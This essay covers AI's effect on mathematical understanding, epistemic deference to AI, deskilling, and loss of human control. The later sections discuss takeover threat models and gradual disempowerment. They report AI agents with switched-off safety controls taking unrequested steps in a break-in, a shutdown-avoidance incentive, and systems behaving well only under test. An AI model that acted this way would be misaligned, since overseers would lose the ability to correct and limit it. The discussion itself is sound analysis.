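These goods used to come together, with a few exceptions, because the only way to establish a hard theorem was for a person to struggle until she understood it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Mathematicians then knew the theorem was true, but few felt they understood why. David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, describes the reverse case in *The fall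 of the theorem economy* (2026). His best theorem came to him while he was preparing a talk, and he added it as a remark on his last slide but never wrote out the proof. He understood the theorem and had achieved something, but his colleagues couldn't rely on it.

AI can now let people know a result that nobody understands and that nobody, or hardly anybody, has achieved.

### How Thurston emptied a field

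In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, of which theorems are only a part. He compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes, as people new to computers sometimes do before realising they didn't want a list. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof reflected a desire to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

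Thurston's best evidence was his own career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which fill a space with layers, roughly as pages fill a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one giving the exact conditions for a space to have a foliation. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject. They advised students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

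Thurston thought foliations still held interesting questions. He blamed the field's decline on his papers, which assumed a background that few readers shared and made the subject hard to enter. He also thought he had misjudged his colleagues by giving them answers when they wanted to understand things for themselves and needed credit for theorems to make a career. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) adds that the 1976 paper that supposedly ended work in the field had called for more of it, because Thurston's method made the foliations hard to picture. Mathematicians have since revived some of the problems.

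He did the opposite with his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He mailed notes on his way of thinking to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish proofs, which left theorems for others to find, and the field thrived. Grigori Perelman proved its central conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a very different method from Thurston's. Thurston had proved a special case and predicted that his proof would probably not extend to the general one.

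This is one man's account, the two subjects differed in other ways too, and he was partly defending himself. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that he never fully published his proof about three-dimensional spaces. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to other people's needs.

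Jaffe and Quinn were right that many people need a reliable result more than an insight, and Thurston accepted that people sometimes want a theorem only to quote it. In a Nautilus essay, a mathematician with 45 years' experience goes much further than Thurston and claims that people can't apply mathematics unless they know why it works. The essay's example is compressed sensing, a technique from the mid-2000s that lets MRI scanners build an image from far fewer measurements. People had to understand several areas of mathematics deeply to invent it.

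That is a good example of how new uses can depend on understanding, but the general claim is false. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. If the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced is as sound as the checks suggest, the test is now certain, and nobody has to follow the 17 million lines to use it. (The practical gain is small, because mathematicians found another test in 2002 that is always right, though slower.)

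### Goals that stopped moving together

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a written version of his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians want. His incomplete list includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training successors and creating things of lasting beauty.

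Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others. A hard problem led to a new technique, which attracted researchers who trained students and wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore judge each other mainly by the problems they solved and leave the other goals unstated. Tao thinks this no longer works because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In 1990, a university that always hired whoever had solved the most open problems would usually have got someone who had deep understanding and could teach others, but in 2026 it might get whoever had the largest computing budget.

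He breaks problem-solving into five stages:

1. A person or a machine generates a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work.
5. It enters the textbooks, usually in a simpler and more general form.

AI has accelerated the first two stages most. Tao expects proofs to pile up before each later stage, a result he calls "proof indigestion". This bottleneck is much like the limit Amdahl's law puts on research. If a theorem used to take two years to prove and eight to absorb, a machine that proves it overnight shortens the whole process only from ten years to eight.

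AI systems will probably get better at explaining, but Tao warns that an explanation can be too smooth. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. When Tao was young, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought out more of them.

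According to Understanding AI, Tao said in July that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major result that had passed every check but that no human could explain. In April, Bessis had described a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI company would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a year, in 2 million lines of Lean. He didn't expect it to happen exactly like that, and it took seven months and 17 million lines.

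Tao suggests authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was probably incomplete in November, since even Alpöge didn't fully understand it.

Mathematicians who now say that understanding was always the point are giving the same reason Thurston gave in 1994. No machine could do research mathematics then, so he wasn't inventing it to protect his colleagues from AI. Giving that reason now can still sound like changing the standard after losing, and Bessis admits that it looks like "an all-too-convenient excuse".

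Not all mathematicians have shared his view, however. G. H. Hardy, perhaps the best-known British mathematician of the early 20th century, called explaining "work for second-rate minds". *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports diverse views about basic values and advises caution about any simple account of what mathematicians value. If a machine proved every theorem first, mathematicians who share Hardy's opinion would lose most of what the subject offered them.

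### A library with every proof in it

In his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. Litt thinks a mathematician who walked in would be "unbelievably excited". She would ask how to prove the Hodge conjecture, or her own pet problem, and work until she understood the answer.

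Gowers fears a vast literature that has no human experts. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, he compares it to the areas of mathematics that exist only in papers from many decades ago that nobody reads any more.

Both could be right, because Litt's mathematician already has years of training, presumably a salary, and a problem she is obsessed with, while Gowers is worried about whether anyone will replace her. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will still be trained, paid and motivated to understand mathematics. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues that whatever the purpose of mathematics is, people can't achieve it without the opportunity to study and think about mathematics.

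Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, takes a position between them. He calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding its product. He argues that machines will make it rarer for a person to be first to a result, but can't take away the "journey" from confusion to understanding, because nobody can make it for somebody else. He adds that a machine's proof doesn't remove anything people already understand. He does see a danger that institutions will stop paying for the journey.

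AI can solve many of the manageable problems that supervisors used to give graduate students as training. Collas points out that students can also use it to test an idea in an afternoon instead of spending months on a wrong question. That helps only if they still do enough of the thinking. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes colleagues' anger that students use language models to avoid the struggle that would prepare them for hard problems. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians.

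Baker notes that most universities employ many mathematicians because many undergraduates take mathematics, so their jobs may be safer than their research. Understanding AI mentions a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Collas cites a review by the economists Ammon Salter and Ben Martin, who found that the benefits of basic research reach society mostly through channels such as trained people, new methods and networks, and only partly through published results. If they are right, a government that cut research posts because AI could supply the theorems would lose most of the benefits it had been paying for.

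The evidence on motivation points both ways. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for finding the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, and volunteers spent years translating her proofs into Lean. Then the company Math Inc drew on their insights and used AI to finish first. Bessis writes that the company's 200,000 lines of code are very hard for anyone else to reuse, and that nobody will get much credit for tidying them up. Patrick Massot, an expert on Lean, feared that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects. Something very similar happened to foliations.

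On the other hand, Kun and Thom built on an AI result that completed their own work, and several people started writing guides to the Riemann proof within days. But these theorems were unusually exciting, and most of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October probably won't attract such eager readers.

People may also become less willing to share problems. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Tao's complaint that companies are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If even a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem, mathematicians have a reason to keep promising ideas secret. Students would then have fewer chances to learn from people who are working on a problem, even if Litt's guides could explain everything in the library.

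Litt is probably right about today's mathematicians, since many already behave as he predicted. Gowers's fear is about their successors, and it will take at least a decade to see whether enough successors appear.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

About 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. Over the next eight months, a working group of 16 wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration has 11 recommendations for individual mathematicians, 8 for mathematical organisations and funders, and 4 for policymakers.

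Individuals should disclose the AI tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, try to credit earlier work, and not list machines as authors. They should also consider whether to use a company's tools at all, even if doing without them delays a result. Organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and could require people to describe the main arguments in a machine's proof. They should also support public laboratories that are independent of industry, and oppose the use of mathematicians' work as training data without consent. Governments should regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing, and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

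Most of this would make it easier to check a result or build on it, but would do less to ensure that there are people to build on it. The working group warns that AI often harms students and early-career mathematicians most, but none of the 23 recommendations is mainly about training them or giving them jobs. Nobody can enforce the declaration against a company, and the working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

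OpenAI did follow part of it in August, when it published solutions to ten open problems and declined to claim human authorship for them. Collas credits the company for this but finds the outcome unsatisfactory, because readers have no author to write to or invite to a seminar.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Gowers questions categorical rules that only humans can receive credit. If an AI system supplied the decisive idea in a proof, a paper that credits only its human author gives a false impression of what that person achieved. The argument for such a rule is that somebody has to answer for mistakes and a machine can't, but a person can answer for work without being its author, as a newspaper editor does for articles she didn't write.

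### Who achieved the proof

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that a person achieves something when they go through a difficult process that leads to a product, and they cause that product competently. A difficult process is one that takes a lot of effort, and competence requires knowing enough about how one's actions bring about the result. A burglar who happens to open a safe after a year of pressing random keys has worked hard, but he didn't open it competently.

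| What the mathematician does | Difficult? | Competently caused? | Her achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a proof alone | Yes | Yes | The proof |
| Guides an AI system that supplies some crucial steps | Yes | In part | Her share of the proof |
| Types in a problem and gets a proof back | No | Hardly | Almost nothing |
| Works through a hard proof in Litt's library | Yes | Yes | Her own understanding |

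By his own account, Alpöge had not mastered some of the parts of the proof that Claude worked out, so he belongs in the second row. Human co-authors don't always understand every part of a joint paper either, but the parts one of them doesn't understand are a colleague's achievement. Whether Claude achieved anything depends on whether it made an effort in Bradford's sense. Using a lot of computing power doesn't obviously count as effort, so those parts of the proof may be nobody's achievement.

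The last row shows what Litt's library would leave intact. The reader didn't discover the proof, but she caused her own understanding of it, and this may have taken months. Tao's struggle with Bourgain's papers was an achievement of this kind. On Bradford's account, someone who re-proves a known theorem without looking it up has achieved even more, since the product doesn't have to be new or useful. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable largely because people exercise their will and reason in them.

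Her emphasis on effort seems to imply that an effortless theorem is no achievement at all. This is awkward because Bessis says that the proof of his best theorem "felt so obvious". The natural reply is that the years of work that made it obvious to him count as effort.

Bradford's conditions also leave out what an achievement means to other people. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who marvels at the human brains behind the papers she reads and feels in conversation with those who came before her. She says she wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs from her favourite band. She may be able to understand a theorem just as well if an AI proved it, but she would have nobody to admire for the proof.

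### Chess and Go after the machines won

Baker expects mathematicians to carry on even if computers do mathematics better, "for the same reason that humans still play chess". Kasparov kept playing after he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, and he remained the highest-rated human player until he retired in 2005. He also promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at using their programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little, so mathematicians may not remain useful as guides for long either.

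Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had also been in a dispute with South Korea's professional Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

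Chess remained popular after computers surpassed the best human players. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members, although many of them rarely play, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. In Japan, the number of Go players has fallen, but the decline began long before AlphaGo. Neither trend shows how machines affected participation, but the chess figures show that a game can flourish even when people know that a phone could beat the world champion.

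Go players also got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It uses a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human play had changed little for decades but rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made new moves more often, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

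Since a program did the grading, players who just copied programs would score well. But such programs easily beat professionals, so the moves they rate highly are probably better. Shin and two colleagues suggested in an earlier paper (2021) that players improved by studying the programs' reasoning, which open-source versions let them inspect, and not just by seeing the winning moves. If mathematicians learn in the same way, they will gain much more from a proof they can question than from millions of lines of unreadable code.

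This only partly supports Litt. The Go professionals already had teachers, rivals and prize money, and organisers kept machines out of their tournaments. The study shows that people can learn a lot from a superior machine when they have strong reasons to try. Gowers doubts that mathematicians will keep such reasons.

Games also differ from research because people can always start a new one, and AlphaGo's wins didn't change that for Go. A theorem has only one first proof, so Duminil-Copin couldn't start again with the questions he lost in October. Mathematicians might agree to leave some problems to people, as chess organisers ban computers, but a company that ignored the agreement could spoil a problem for everyone by solving it first.

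People also value games mainly for the playing. If a machine could show them the best move in every position, they would have just as much reason to enjoy a match between two humans. Some mathematicians feel this way about their own work. In *Knowledge Collapse*, Harris recalls that Pierre Deligne, a winner of the Abel Prize, chose his career when he learned that he could earn a living "by playing". But taxpayers support research partly because they want results. If machines supply those more cheaply, mathematicians will need to give taxpayers another reason to fund their work, and only a small number of chess players make a living from chess.

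The difference between chess and mathematics can also work in mathematicians' favour. Bessis objects to the prediction that mathematics will become a hobby for a few eccentrics, on the grounds that the public can safely ignore chess but not mathematics. When a hospital buys a scanner, for example, somebody has to know whether the theorem behind its software applies to the patients being scanned.

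## Who should be believed, and who stays in control

Suppose the hospital buys the scanner and a program that reads the scans. A radiologist sees no tumour in a scan, but the program reports one. On past scans, the program was right 95% of the time and she was right 80%. If she wants to be right as often as possible, it seems she should accept the program's answer, even if she can't see what it found.

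The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended a general version of this reasoning in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She adapted it from Joseph Raz, who had argued, roughly, that a government has authority over people when they would act better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains how the argument would apply to machines, though he rejects its conclusion:

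1. On a certain kind of question, the machine is right more often than the person.
2. The person wants to be right.
3. If she weighs the machine's answer against her own reasons, she will sometimes overrule it, and she will be wrong more often as a result.
4. So she should replace her own reasons with the machine's answer.

Suppose the radiologist and the program read 100 scans and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 23. The program will be right about 19 of those (0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19) and she will be right about 4 (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04), so the program is right in about 83% of disagreements. If she always follows it, she will be right 95% of the time. If she trusts herself in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls to about 91%.

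But that conclusion goes too far, because her opinion is useful even if it never changes her best guess. She and the AI agree on the other 77 scans and are right about 76 of them, or nearly 99%. If she keeps her opinion, she knows which answers are almost certain and which call for another test, instead of having to be equally confident about every scan.

Philosophers have disputed the argument on other grounds. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) denies that Raz's argument about governments carries over to beliefs. Drivers must all obey the same traffic rules to avoid collisions, but a radiologist can keep her doubts without causing that kind of problem. Jennifer Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that people should neither always replace their own reasons nor always add to them. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems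 can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. That may be right about the word "expertise", but people can rely on things that lack it, as they do with thermometers.

### Changing the assumptions

The 83% figure assumes that the radiologist and the program make mistakes independently, and that she knows the program's success rate. But the program may tend to make the same mistakes she does, perhaps because it learned from scans that radiologists had labelled. She may also not know how well it works on patients like hers.

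| Assumption | Program right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 83% | 99% |
| She makes every mistake the program makes, and others | 100% | 94% |
| The program is equally likely to be 95% or 65% reliable on such patients | 50% | 94% |

If she and the program tend to make the same mistakes, she has more reason to follow it when they disagree, but their agreement is much less reassuring. A second opinion from a copy of the same program would be even less useful. If she doesn't know how reliable the program is, she may not be able to tell from a disagreement which of them is right.

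Lange thinks people should defer to a reliable system by default unless the question lies outside the area where people have tested it, it shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably didn't consider. He believes few current systems would easily qualify for deference.

People could easily abuse the exception for new evidence. If the radiologist and the program make mistakes independently, the odds are 19 to 4 against her when they disagree. She should overrule the program only if her extra evidence is about five times as likely to appear when the program is wrong as when it is right. Knowing that a surgeon left a metal clip where the program reports a tumour might meet that standard. A feeling that the scan looks harmless would not, because her 80% accuracy already reflects such feelings.

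A good record is also little reason to trust a system that may mislead. Imagine a financial advice app that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly but recommends its owner's overpriced pension fund on the other, where bad advice costs users most. The app doesn't need to intend to mislead, since its developer can train it to make that recommendation. The companies that train AI systems face plenty of social and economic pressure, which weakens Lange's suggestion that these systems have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they face no such pressure themselves.

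Questions of value are different because nobody can check how often a program answers them correctly. An 80-year-old woman deciding whether to have a heart operation should probably accept a reliable program's estimate of her chances. But nobody has an answer key for how much another year of life is worth to her compared with three months in hospital. Even if there are moral truths that a machine could know better than she does, people would already need to know them to check its record. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and choosing whom to marry is a plausible example.

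Mathematicians can often accept a theorem from Claude without trusting Claude, because a proof checker can verify the proof. Few other professions have a comparable tool.

### What deference costs

If the radiologist follows the program for ten years, she may get worse at reading scans. If her accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the program will be right in 89% of their disagreements instead of 83%, which gives her even more reason to follow it. Each decision to follow it is reasonable, but she may end up unable to notice when the program fails.

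In a survey of US health-care workers cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence on this comes from 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI aid. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

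This was not a randomised experiment, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. For instance, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result does not rule out a fall of up to about 24% in their odds of finding one, which is still smaller than the 31% fall estimated for adenomas in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues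 point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, so the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using it.

Randomised experiments give better evidence about causes, though they measure only short-term effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had some people solve fraction problems with a chatbot that had the answers, and others solve them without one. They then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57%, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%.

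In the repeat, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost as many as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. They were paid the same whether or not their answers were right, so the experiment measured willingness to make an effort as well as skill. Each session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show what years of use would do.

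Calculators presumably have a similar effect, and few people mind. In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026), Liu accepts the comparison but says that AI lets people hand over reasoning in many subjects at once. The design of the tool matters too. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 school students. Those who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam than those who had practised without AI, but an AI tutor that made students work on the problems had no such negative effect.

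Lange hopes his approach will preserve expertise, because people have to stay alert for reasons to overrule the machine. That seems optimistic, since a radiologist who is wrong in five out of six disagreements will probably stop looking for exceptions. Hospitals could do more to preserve her skill by having her read some scans before she sees the program's answer, which would also show whether she was getting worse.

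### Gorillas and the second species

If the hospital can no longer check the program, its doctors still sign the reports, but the program in effect determines what is in them. Governments and companies might come to depend on machines in the same way. This would be a less dramatic loss of control than the one many people who worry about AI have in mind.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a similar concern as the "second species argument". In outline:

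1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. If people build such systems, the systems will gain control of humanity's future.

If all four are true, people will end up in roughly the position of gorillas. An intelligence explosion would make this happen faster, but the argument doesn't require one.

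One objection to the second premise is that a tool need not have aims of its own. Jerry Kaplan, a technology entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the writer Yascha Mounk that AI systems are products without independent goals. He thinks they can still be dangerous, like a toy a child might choke on, so companies should test them properly. He blames the break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's badly designed test. The company had switched off its safety controls, and the thousand agents were one program running many times in parallel.

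Kaplan is right to hold the company responsible, but people can lose control of a system that has no desires. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it blocks its opponent's plans better than any human player. OpenAI's agents also took steps that nobody had asked for, whether or not that counts as having a goal. And developers have a commercial reason to build agents, because customers will pay for a system that completes a long project without constant instructions.

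The way developers train models gives the third premise some support. They reward results and cannot tell from the weights what a system has learned to aim for, so it may pursue something slightly different from what they intended outside the training environment. Russell adds that almost any aim gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". These are reasons to expect some conflicts, but a small difference in aims needn't lead to a struggle for power. A system might also learn to accept correction. Developers can test for that, but a system that behaves well only during tests would pass.

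The fourth premise depends most on the comparison with gorillas. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that intelligence is not the same as power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people owe their power to technology rather than to intelligence alone. The history of gorillas supports them. People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they posed little threat to gorillas as a species. People became a serious threat only after they had large populations, farming, guns and chainsaws. A very intelligent system with no money, no machines and no access to other computers might also have little power.

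Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend limiting the power of AI systems directly, by monitoring them, auditing them and giving each one only the access it needs. Gorillas never had the chance to decide what access humans would get, but people already control cleverer people in much this way. For example, a company treasurer may be more intelligent than the auditor, but she still can't move the money without a second signature.

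Advocates of the second species argument have two replies. First, AI systems don't have to spend 50,000 years inventing technology, since people have already invented it and are connecting AI to it. Second, the treasurer is only slightly cleverer than the auditor. A much more capable system might find unforeseen ways around the rules, or persuade someone to provide the second signature. So intelligence makes power easier to acquire but doesn't guarantee it. The fourth premise is most plausible if people give AI systems a lot of access before they know how to limit it.

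### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in AI ability. They say economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people's work. Wages have made up around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even dictators need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

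If machines did most of this work better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. A country that kept its human officials and soldiers might fear falling behind its rivals. Everyone might prefer a slower change, but nobody would want to slow down alone. Klowden and Tao describe a similar "prisoner's dilemma" among organisations that have adopted AI hastily because their competitors were doing so.

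Governments would then have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. In the milder outcome, people would be richer than today but have less and less say in what happened. In the worse one, machines would outbid them for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

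Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of taxing the machines' output and paying everyone an income, because it would make people dependent on the state just when the state depended less on them. They think any attempt to use one institution to correct another could shift the problem in this way, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

The oil comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world after decades of large oil revenues. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on taxpayers. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, but politicians court them because they vote.

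Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army, and that pensioners have children and grandchildren who work. Every government so far has needed many people to work and fight for it, so nobody knows whether votes would still constrain a government that needed few human workers or soldiers. The argument also depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for their shared assumption that technological progress will continue without interruption.

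### Losing one without the other

People could keep control of AI even if it surpasses them intellectually. Chess programs can beat every human player, for example, but organisers still decide where players may use them. Kaplan seems to expect something similar on a larger scale, since he has suggested that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence and still considers it very unlikely that AI will cause human extinction. To keep control of a system, people need to be able to limit what it can do, notice when it goes wrong and replace it, but they don't need to be better than it at mathematics.

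People could also lose control to machines that think less well than they do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the competence of the AI involved as "variable". A company might replace its staff with a mediocre system because it is cheap, and then find that nobody remembers how to do the work. Most people could also lose control to other people if a few owners or officials commanded the machines.

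A very simple program can do a lot of damage once a government relies on it. From 2015 Australia used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It spread their yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed for the other half appeared to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, so the scheme could count the benefits she received while unemployed as overpayments. The government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom struggled to get the mistake corrected.

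In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later repaid the money. Lawyers could explain what was wrong because the calculation was a simple average. People challenging a decision by a system with billions of weights might need another machine to find out whether they had a case.
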